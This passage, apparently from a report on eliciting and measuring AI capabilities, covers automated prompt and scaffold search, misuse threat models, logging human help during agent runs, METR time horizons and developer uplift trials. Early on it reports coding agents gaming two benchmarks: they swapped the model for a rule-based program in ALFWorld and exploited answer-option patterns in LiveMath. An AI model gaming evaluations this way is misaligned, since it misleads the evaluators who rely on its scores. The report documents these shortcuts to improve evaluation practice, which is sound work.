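| SpreadsheetBench | Edit spreadsheets | 36.1% → 42.9% | 27.7% → 69.4% |
| OfficeQA | Find figures in US Treasury bulletins | 22.1% → 45.9% | 32.2% → 53.9% |
| SearchQA | Answer questions from web extracts | 75.9% → 77.2% | 76.4% → 82.4% |
| ALFWorld | Do household tasks in a text game | 73.1% → 56.7% | 57.8% → 99.8% |
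| LiveMath | Answer multiple-choice mathematics questions | 14.7% → 28.8% | 26.1% → 64.9% |

The last two rows are misleading. In ALFWorld, almost every coding agent replaced GPT-5.4-mini with an ordinary program that played the game by fixed rules, so the final system never called the model. In LiveMath, most of them found a pattern in the answer options that revealed some of the answers. Both shortcuts also worked on the held-out test tasks, so somebody had to inspect what the agents had built to find them.

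The first three rows are better evidence. Automatic search gained far more than the human-written skill on spreadsheets and somewhat more on web extracts, but slightly less on the Treasury questions. It also cost very little. Agents with $5, the price of five minutes of an expert's time at $60 an hour, did only about three points worse on average than agents with $25. People still have to collect examples with known answers and write a program to score them, which is much harder for a task such as planning a laboratory experiment.

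*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 searches on eight models, at a total cost of about $800. Some searches failed to improve on the original prompt. Others helped enough to change how the models ranked. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that rankings changed, and recommends optimising the prompt for each model before comparing them. Its experiments left out reasoning models. They also ran each search only once, so luck may explain some of the changes in ranking.

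A better scaffold may make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do, or enable it to do new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects with pass@k. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges in a case, an automatically improved scaffold raised a small open model's pass@1 by 25 points but its pass@64 by only three. Within 64 attempts, the model solved 53 of the 100 tasks with the old scaffold, and 49 of those plus seven others with the new one. An attacker who could make 64 attempts and recognise a success would have gained little from the better scaffold.

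On HotpotQA, where a model must search for facts and combine them, retries could not replace a better scaffold. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used the question itself as its second search query, and the model never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name found in the first search. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. An evaluator who had seen only the 128 failures would have ruled out success rates above about 2%, which was correct for the original scaffold but far below the 95% the model achieved with the improved one.

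### Whether the evaluators match the people they stand in for

No evaluator can try every prompt and scaffold, so a safety claim has to rest on an argument that the search was thorough enough. In the Redwood Research article on elicitation and risk, Josh Clymer gives such an argument for cases where the danger is that people might misuse the model. In what he calls *human-bounding elicitation*, a team of testers stands in for those people. If the testers are at least as able as the potential misusers and still cannot get a dangerous result, the misusers probably cannot either.

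The argument therefore depends on comparing labour and skill. Clymer gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would outnumber the likely pool of terrorists acting alone and probably have more skill per person, but would be a poor substitute for a large state programme.

METR asks less of evaluators than Clymer does. It does not expect them to rule out that, if another team tried 100 strategies, one might bring a large improvement within a week. If a model has millions of users, somebody may well try those 100 strategies. A prompt that scored well on a benchmark by luck won't help an attacker, but a user who finds one that really works can share it with all the others.

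Evaluators can recruit skilled people from outside their own teams. The British institute did this by offering a bounty for agent scaffolds, which Wang, Arbeid and colleagues announced in *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*. Evaluators can also rely on the developer's experience. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, drew partly on what OpenAI said about elicitation. When evaluators do this, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of how hard it tried.

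The argument weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then retrain it, and Clymer doubts that a developer could assemble a team to match the whole machine-learning research community. But he argues that terrorists acting alone would mostly depend on published methods, which the testers can read too. This covers only methods published by the time of the test, and someone might publish a much better scaffold a year later. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can then repeat the test and restrict access if the result is worrying. If the weights are public, the developer can repeat the test but cannot recall the copies, so it would have to forecast before publishing them how far future methods might improve the model.

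### What papers disclose and what evaluators should record

Most published evaluations leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They could obtain the full text of about a quarter and used a language model to extract the details.

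| Detail | Share of full-text papers that gave it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All settings that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% among papers published in 2023 to 3% in early 2026. The 71.9% is less reassuring than it looks because it includes any paper that describes its prompting, however poor the prompt.

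Many papers also do not identify the model they tested. The audit recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the strongest one tested in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026. Only 207 of these papers named such a model. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT" without a version, which the audit generally treated as GPT-3.5.

The strongest model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, and for those Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions a newer model or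 better elicitation would overturn.

They propose a checklist of 13 items, including the exact model version, the reasoning mode, the tools and the prompting strategy. None of the items covers the human work that went into the prompt. Evaluators could add that in a few lines, as in this invented record:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Hours of work | 40 |
| Who did it | One software engineer with no security training |
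| Variants tried | 20 prompts, one scaffold |
| Scores | 62% on 100 development tasks, 56% on 100 test tasks |
| Who can reuse the result | Anyone, because the prompt is public |

Evaluators can use the hours to calculate the set-up cost in the formula for expected cost per success. At $60 an hour, 40 hours cost $2,400, which adds $240 per success if there are ten successes and $2.40 if there are a thousand. The engineer's background shows which threat models the result applies to, since an amateur might never have found the same prompt. If software did the searching, the record should include its cost and the number of candidates it tried. Kim and colleagues' software, for example, generated 40 scaffolds in a single run on HotpotQA.

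Whether others can copy a prompt may matter more than how many hours it took to write. If a prompt that took 40 hours to write is public, the next user can reuse it with almost no effort, and an amateur can use what a specialist wrote. Evaluators have good reason to keep a prompt secret if it helps a model attack computer networks, but they can still report how long it took to write and what a newcomer would need to know to write a similar one.

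A prompt or scaffold may not work as well on other models or tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes automatic improvements that carried over to five other models, with an average gain of 4.7 points on olympiad-level mathematics. When Kim and colleagues applied an improved scaffold to three new sets of classification tasks, it raised pass@1 slightly on two, but its pass@64 was lower than the original scaffold's on all three. The record should therefore name the models and tasks the prompt was tried on.

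## Recording human help during a run

Readers can judge the human steering in a run only if someone records it. OpenAI's account of its First Proof entry, for example, described several kinds of help but did not say how many times people helped or how many hours they spent.

A useful log has one entry for each time a person steps in. It gives the wording of the message, the minutes the person spent and what the message supplied. An *idea* is something the model had not proposed, a *correction* tells it that something it did is wrong, and *permission* only lets it carry on with its own plan. This invented log covers an agent repairing a program:

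| Time into the run | What the engineer did | What it supplied | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Let the agent install a testing tool | Permission | 1 |
| 0:50 | Pointed out that it was editing an old copy of the file | Correction | 5 |
| 1:30 | Told it to examine the login function | Idea | 25 |
| 2:05 | Agreed to its plan to rerun the tests | Permission | 1 |

The engineer typed the hint about the login function in seconds, but spent the rest of the 25 minutes reading the agent's work to find where it had gone wrong. A log of only the typing time would therefore omit most of the 32 minutes of active human time.

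The log also needs a clear end point. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) lists four steering events for a short paper that an agent wrote: the original brief, an instruction to go back and find a more significant idea, a clarification of the page limit, and comments on the draft. The count of four doesn't include a later step, in which a person prompted another model to reformat the paper and check its citations.

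### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Few readers will work through a full log. The Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia, the agent that tried 700 Erdős problems, proposed two shorter forms. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, first grade each result by who did the mathematics:

| Level | Who did the mathematics |
|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core; the AI did secondary work such as literature searches or routine proofs |
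| C, collaboration | People and the AI each contributed something essential |
| A, essentially autonomous | The AI produced the core without essential human intervention |

The significance rating runs from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough), and a 2 means that a research journal could publish the result. The second form is a *human–AI interaction card*, which lists in order what people asked or did and what each system returned, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

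The card for Erdős problem 1051, which concerns rapidly converging series, has five steps. Mathematicians gave Aletheia the problem as originally stated, and Aletheia solved it. They then proved a more general version themselves and asked for a further generalisation. Gemini Deep Think, another Google system, proposed one with only informal reasoning to support it. The mathematicians extended it again, wrote a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the result cannot be improved.

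Feng and colleagues grade Aletheia's original solution as A1 and the resulting paper as C2. A single grade for the whole project would not have shown that the part the AI did alone was too slight for a research paper.

The card doesn't record the hours spent or the number of failed prompts. It also makes the work look tidier than it was, since the same paper describes this interaction as too messy to replicate exactly. A card also doesn't show how people chose the problem. Another of the team's papers was rated A2 after three plain queries and no hints, but it came from a wider test in which the AI made no progress on most problems.

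### One-time corrections and the tenth run

Some help during a run is really set-up effort, because people can save it and reuse it. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, describe an agent system that spent several weeks studying how adsorbed molecules change the surface of a copper–zinc catalyst. People could step in only through logged messages and approvals, and they did so 16 times. The total, H, has two parts:

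H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap is one-time capability building, and H_run is the oversight that every run needs. Four of the 16 interventions belong to H_cap: three technical corrections and a rule for rejecting unreliable results. All four became reusable instructions for the agent. The other 12 were the original research question, two changes of goal, and nine approvals at decision points.

If all 16 interventions recurred in every run, ten runs would need 160. If the four corrections never recurred, ten runs would need 4 + (10 × 12) = 124, and the tenth run would need 12 instead of 16.

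That is only a quarter fewer interventions, but the saving in time could be much larger or smaller. Suppose each correction took two hours and every other intervention took ten minutes. The first run would then take ten hours of human time and the tenth only two. If corrections took ten minutes and the others took two hours, the first run would take 24 hours and 40 minutes and the tenth 24 hours. The published log doesn't record how long interventions took, so we cannot tell which case is closer to what happened.

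Both calculations also assume that no new faults appear in later runs. Fei and colleagues report that none of the four problems came back, but they observed only one run. In the first case, two new faults at two hours each would triple the human time spent on the tenth run.

Even this careful log leaves some doubt about which contributions were human. One correction fixed a calculation that kept restarting without making progress. The list of interventions counts the fix as human help, and an appendix refers to "a one-time human diagnosis", but the main text credits MatHarness with tracing the cause.

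Permission can also matter a great deal. One of the nine approvals moved computing time to extra calculations, and these overturned the draft paper's main claim. The system's own auditing agent had found the weakness in that claim, so the person supplied no ideas. But if the person had refused, the error might have stayed in the paper.

### How often people step in

Logs from many tasks can show how common such help is. Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, studied the development of their own language model using 769 task records from 56 participants, whom they asked to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. Among the 588 tasks with a usable answer, human intervention allowed work to resume in 76%, agents recovered on their own in 23%, and the difficulty remained unresolved in 1%.

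People mostly gave information and advice. In 35% of the 588 cases they added context or clarified the requirements, and in another 35% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method. They edited part of the work in 3% and took it over in under 1%. Diagnoses and changes of method are in the same survey category, so the data can't be used to separate corrections from ideas.

The 76% would probably be lower if it included difficulties of every size. Participants reported only the worst difficulty in each task, from memory, and agents may have fixed many smaller faults that nobody noticed.

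The number of agent actions per human prompt is easier to collect. Among 22 of the participants, the daily median rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks. Guo and colleagues warn against reading this as growing autonomy, because people still made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters. In the most common pattern, the AI proposed a method and a person selected it. A log should therefore record the options the person rejected, since a person contributes more by choosing one of five plans than by approving the only one offered.

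*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use coding agents, reports that in the six months before September, over half of successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The agent may have run for much more or less time than that. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and the analysis left out uncertain outcomes. The survey cites this finding as agreeing with its own.

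The two findings agree only loosely. The survey looked at tasks that ran into trouble, while OpenAI looked at tasks that ended well and grouped those with one intervention with those with twenty. Neither finding shows how many tasks would have failed without the help. Comparing assisted with unassisted tasks would not settle this, because people tend to step in when a task is going badly. Assisted tasks could therefore fail more often even if the help works.

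### Why the number of interventions can mislead

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) logged 22 human inputs while a research agent ran 78 experiments over 25.5 hours. The agent was trying to improve a method for predicting another model's decisions, partly from that model's internal workings.

| Type of input | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and process | 15 | Restarting the agent after an interruption |
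| Research direction | 3 | Suggesting a bolder approach |
| Constraint | 1 | Ruling out changes to the test inputs |
| Code | 3 | Rewriting the evaluation program |

The three messages about research direction had different effects. After 21 experiments had brought little progress, the researchers told the agent to "try more radical approaches". The agent then devised its first version that beat the strongest existing technique on the development tests. A similar message almost seven hours later led to four and a half hours of experiments that all made performance worse. The third message encouraged the agent to test an idea it had set aside, but the idea did not help.

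Zhong and colleagues call the first of these messages, four words of encouragement, the most consequential intervention, although the agent thought of the specific method itself. The researchers had also made the evaluation program five times faster, and the agent used the new version from experiment 22, the first one after that message. Readers therefore cannot tell from the log how much of the later progress came from the encouragement and how much from faster testing.

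More help does not always produce better work. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) ran the same research system on ten machine-learning topics under seven levels of supervision. With no help, the system produced two papers that met the quality threshold. It produced five when a person stepped in at every stage, and seven when a person helped only at six important decision points. On one topic, the unaided system compared eight methods and got identical results for all of them. In the run with targeted help, a person asked it to check that the methods produced different results.

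A difference between seven and five topics could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that more interventions mean more useful help. A table in the paper lists 6 interventions for targeted help and 23 for help at every stage, but the text gives 19 and 29.

The number of rounds also depends on the user's standards. In *How Many Tries We Need Using Coding Agents* (Gorman, 2026), a software trainer disputes the view that needing fewer tries means a developer is better at using the tools. He needed many rounds to build a teaching tool that satisfied him. He compares the film director Stanley Kubrick, who shot many takes, with Ed Wood, who rarely shot more than one.

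*Turns to acceptance* is a measure with exactly this weakness. It is the number of exchanges, each a user's message and the model's reply, before the user judges the answer good enough. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared three kinds of prompt on everyday tasks such as planning a holiday:

| Prompt | Mean turns to acceptance | Mean quality score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Short and basic | 1.00 | 5.67 |
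| Rewritten with a checklist | 1.00 | 7.50 |
| Model asks questions first | 1.96 | 6.67 |

The first two kinds took the same number of turns, although their quality differs by almost two points. As Ghosh explains, the evaluators did not revise the basic prompts after weak answers. A different person also judged each of the three models in the study, so a strict judge could make a model look worse. Evaluators can avoid much of this by setting a standard beforehand, such as a score of at least 7, and counting the turns until an answer meets it.

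### Rerunning the task without the hint

The most direct way to measure what a hint contributed is to repeat the task without it and compare the success rates. The engineer with the crashing program has only five attempts to compare. Her final prompt failed four times without the hint and succeeded once with it. Even if the hint made no difference, there was a one-in-five chance that the single success would come on the attempt with the hint.

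Suppose another run contains one hint and 50 routine approvals. The evaluator repeats it 20 times under each of three conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Hint and approvals | 14 |
| Approvals but no hint | 4 |
| Hint, with an automatic "yes" in place of each approval | 13 |

Removing the hint lowers the success rate from 70% to 20%. With so few runs, the true difference could be from about 23 to 77 percentage points, but the hint clearly matters. Software can replace the 50 approvals with no clear loss, even though a simple count would have attributed 98% of the human help to them.

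The test also shows how many extra attempts could replace the hint. At a success rate of 20%, six independent attempts give a 74% chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single attempt with the hint. Someone who can run six attempts and recognise a working repair could therefore do without the engineer's hint. If all 20 runs without the hint had failed, the evaluator could rule out only success rates above about 14%, and the hint might be indispensable.

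The average difference between runs with and without help can hide changes on individual tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) tested an agent on 165 web tasks with and without written guidance. With guidance, the agent solved only six more tasks overall, but the outcome changed on 34 tasks. It solved 20 only with guidance and 14 only without it. Some of the guidance sent the agent to the wrong page. If guidance made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 40% of the time, so the evaluators would need to run each task repeatedly to tell which changes the guidance caused.

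On the 20 tasks solved only with guidance, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. The paper treats this as stronger evidence than the net gain. But every unguided run in that group had failed, and failed runs often last longer, so part of the fall comes from how the group was chosen.

The evaluator also has to decide where each rerun begins. Starting from a copy saved just before the hint isolates the hint's effect, but keeps the benefit of any earlier help. Starting from the beginning tests the model without that help, though the model may never reach the point where the hint would apply. In both cases, a person who knows the answer can easily give it away in a later correction, so it is safer to write the remaining messages in advance.

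Repeating long projects takes a lot of computing time. The MatHarness study used about 970 hours of GPU time, so 20 runs with a hint and 20 without would take almost 39,000. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomising the help within each run instead. Whenever the agent reaches a point where a reviewer might check its next action, software randomly determines whether the check takes place. One run can contain many such points, so the evaluator learns more from each run.

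The effect of a check is the difference between the expected final result with it and without it, given everything that has happened so far. This effect depends on what help comes later. A first review adds little if a second reviewer would catch the same mistake, but it may be essential if nobody looks again. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effect both with later checks continuing at random and with no later checks. In simulated customer service, reviewing the agent's actions raised the success rate for several kinds of order handling. On a second benchmark, the effect varied with the agent and the ability being tested.

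This method averages over many similar situations, so it works best for help that recurs. There is almost nothing to average when the help is a single insight that a person has in the third week of a project.

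## Time to success and the two clocks it uses

The engineer's log added up to 32 minutes of active human time in a run that lasted more than two hours. Those 32 minutes are a *time to success*, which measures how long a person working with AI takes to finish a task. A *time horizon* also uses human hours, but it measures the model alone. It is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do the task without AI.

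If a good programmer would take eight hours to repair the fault unaided, it is an eight-hour task, even though the engineer spent only 32 minutes on it with the model's help. The unaided time measures the task's difficulty, and the assisted time measures what a person and a model achieve together. The two clocks can easily lead to different conclusions about capability, since a model that often succeeds by itself may save an expert no time if the expert has to check every line.

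### How METR fits a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, mostly to do software, machine-learning and security tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and it may take someone who knows the program much less.

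Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a review of its modelling assumptions. It can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

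80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If two hypothetical models both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but β is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, their 80% horizons are three hours and six hours. The second model succeeds more often than the first on 90-minute tasks (98% compared with 89%) but less often on 24-hour tasks (20% compared with 33%).

Like any average score, a 50% time horizon hides differences between tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length may be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would therefore help mainly with the last third.

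METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require far more tasks. METR (2026) estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Even the 50% figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. In one check, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The changed results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The formula predicts near-perfect results on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and stretch it to the right. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

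METR also found that a single value of β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate value for each. If all models do share one β, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the apparent differences in steepness between models are mostly noise.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. The interval is so wide because the test contained few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

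Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

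The trend has been steep on any of these readings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the best 50% horizon at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

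The gains are clearest where software can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The newest models had still improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar", though that improvement is hard to convert into hours.

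### How the token budget changes the horizon

AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks and prefers the 80% level. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and accepted that this understated what they could do. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI later repeated the calculation with a limit of 50 million tokens. The estimated 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The models were unchanged and received no additional human help.

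A token limit shortens the horizon because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. The limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine where the curve falls. A model that would have finished a ten-hour task with 20 million tokens counts as having failed it if the limit is lower.

The token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released in the year before the study, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons seemed to double every eight months under the lower limit, they would seem to double every five months under the higher one.

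The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the rise itself. When AISI described its tasks in the earlier article, the longest took about 12 hours. Only six took eight hours or more, and few people had worked through those. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI said then that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. A 14-hour estimate from tasks like these depends on extending the curve past the data, so the true value could be much longer.

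### People who never finish

When an attempt reaches the token limit, the evaluator knows that success would have taken more tokens than the limit, but not how many more. Trials with people have the same problem, and the arithmetic is easy to get wrong.

Suppose ten people each have eight hours to do a task with a model's help. Four finish, after 2, 3, 5 and 7 hours, and the other six are still working when the time runs out. The finishers took 4.25 hours on average, but it would be misleading to report that as the time the task takes, because it leaves out the six people who didn't finish within eight hours.

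That average leaves out 48 hours of work by the six people who didn't finish. All ten people spent 65 hours and produced four successes, which is 16.25 hours per success. Dividing the average time per person (6.5 hours) by the success rate (40%) gives the same result. This is the formula for expected cost per success, with hours in place of dollars.

An employer who gives people eight hours each at the task, one after another, until somebody succeeds should expect to pay for 16.25 hours. Estimating how long a single person would take with no time limit is much harder. If the chance of finishing in the next hour stayed constant, the average would also be 16.25 hours, and half of all people would finish within about 11. But perhaps the six who did not finish lacked some knowledge and never would have. We cannot tell these cases apart because the trial stopped at eight hours.

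A *survival curve* presents the results without having to guess. The name comes from medicine, where the curve plots the share of patients still alive, and here it plots the share of people who have not yet finished:

| Hours worked | People who have finished | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 70% |
| 7 | 4 | 60% |
| 8 (time limit) | 4 | 60% |

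The median time to success is the point at which the curve falls to 50%. This curve never falls that far, so the median is more than eight hours, but its exact value is unknown. An evaluator who dropped the six unfinished cases would report a median of four hours. One who recorded them as finishing at eight hours would report eight, which is also too low.

The evaluator can still report that a quarter of the people finished within five hours and 40% within eight. With only ten people, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 12% to 74%.

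People sometimes leave before the time limit. Suppose one of the six leaves after four hours to catch a train. She counts as unfinished up to that point and then drops out of the calculation. When the third person finishes at five hours, seven people are still working, so the curve falls by a seventh, from 80% to 69%. At seven hours, one of the remaining six finishes and the curve falls to 57%. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay. If she left because she was stuck, the curve falls too quickly and the task looks easier than it is.

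Ignoring unfinished cases can even make a better model look worse. Suppose ten similar people use a stronger model. The four fastest finish after 1.5, 2, 4 and 6 hours. Four others, who would have run out of time with the old model, finish after 7, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.5 hours. The finishers' average rises from 4.25 hours to about 5.4, although the fastest people got faster and twice as many people succeeded. The time per success falls from 16.25 hours to about 7.4, and half the group finishes within seven hours.

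The same issue affects METR's time horizons, because METR rates the length of a task by how long it took the people who succeeded. If the first ten people had been working without AI, METR would have rated this a 3.8-hour task.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. With those attempts included, the tasks are longer than METR assumed, so a model that completes them is credited with a longer time horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis because the correction affects old and new models alike.

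METR's own review suggests an error in the opposite direction. METR found that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Given this noise, the tasks that appear longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR overestimated most. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The two corrections could roughly cancel, though nobody has shown this yet.

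### Why METR's developer trials became hard to interpret

A time to success is little evidence of uplift unless it is compared with the time the same work takes without AI. METR made that comparison in a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

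That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much, and it was never precise. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if the effects of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The estimates range from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's results were unreliable.

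| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had held back certain tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

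Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer kept the tenth task out of the trial, METR would find no saving.

The result is the same if the developer submits the tenth task, has to do it without AI and gives up, as long as the analysis includes only finished tasks. Some developers did finish fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This time the unfinished tasks are concentrated on one side of the comparison, so leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it is. METR (2026) therefore thinks the second trial probably understates the speed-up and is only very weak evidence of its size.

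Parallel agents caused a different problem, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran. If three agents each run for an hour and the developer spends 20 minutes on each, adding up the times from start to finish gives three hours, although the developer worked for only one. Active human time gives the right total, but developers found it hard to work out afterwards how long they had spent on each task.

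### A fixed task with eight active hours

One way to avoid these problems is to give everyone the same task and let everyone use AI. METR tried this in a November 2026 pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training.

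Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Under this design, nobody has to work without AI or has a reason to withhold a task. Counting only active hours also excludes time when the model works alone.

The 1.8 is a preliminary figure from one task, and METR published it as a research note, which goes through less review than its main reports. The speed-up can also be sensitive to small errors, especially when people progress slowly near the crossing point. Suppose that users of the newer model have cut the running time by 38% after 3.5 hours, 40% after 4.4 and 42% after six. If users of the older model have cut it by 40% after eight hours, the speed-up is 1.8. An error of two percentage points in the older model's result would change the speed-up to 2.3 (at 38%) or 1.3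 (at 42%).

The trial also cannot show how long the Opus 4.6 group would have needed to match any improvement the Fable 5 group made after 4.4 hours, because it stopped at eight hours.

The 1.8 estimates the uplift from switching models for a researcher who already uses Opus 4.6. It doesn't estimate the uplift over working without AI, because no group in this comparison worked that way. A model that runs for two minutes between messages and one that runs overnight could also require the same active human time, so an evaluator should report the model's fees and the total time that passed as well.

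The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes comparing the two clocks by estimating how long a task would take without AI and then timing an engineer who does it with the latest model. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would take 80 hours without AI. Because the unaided time is estimated rather than measured, testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost around $10,000.

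The saving comes from using an estimate instead of a measurement. If an engineer finished the interpreter in one hour, the estimate of 80 hours would give a speed-up of 80. But if that estimate were only as accurate as METR's, a range that contained the true speed-up 80% of the time would run from 20 to 320.

Such a large ratio can also mislead because people choose different work once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work. For example, an analyst who used to spend an hour drawing a chart might now need only half an hour with AI. She instead builds an interactive dashboard, which takes two hours with AI and would have taken 40 without. Her uplift is 2 on the old task and 20 on the new one. If she values the dashboard as much as five charts, the value of her work per hour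 has risen by a factor of 2.5.

METR also asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was that large. It had already found in the 2025 trial that developers' estimates of their own speed could be quite unreliable.

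## Trials with novices and experts

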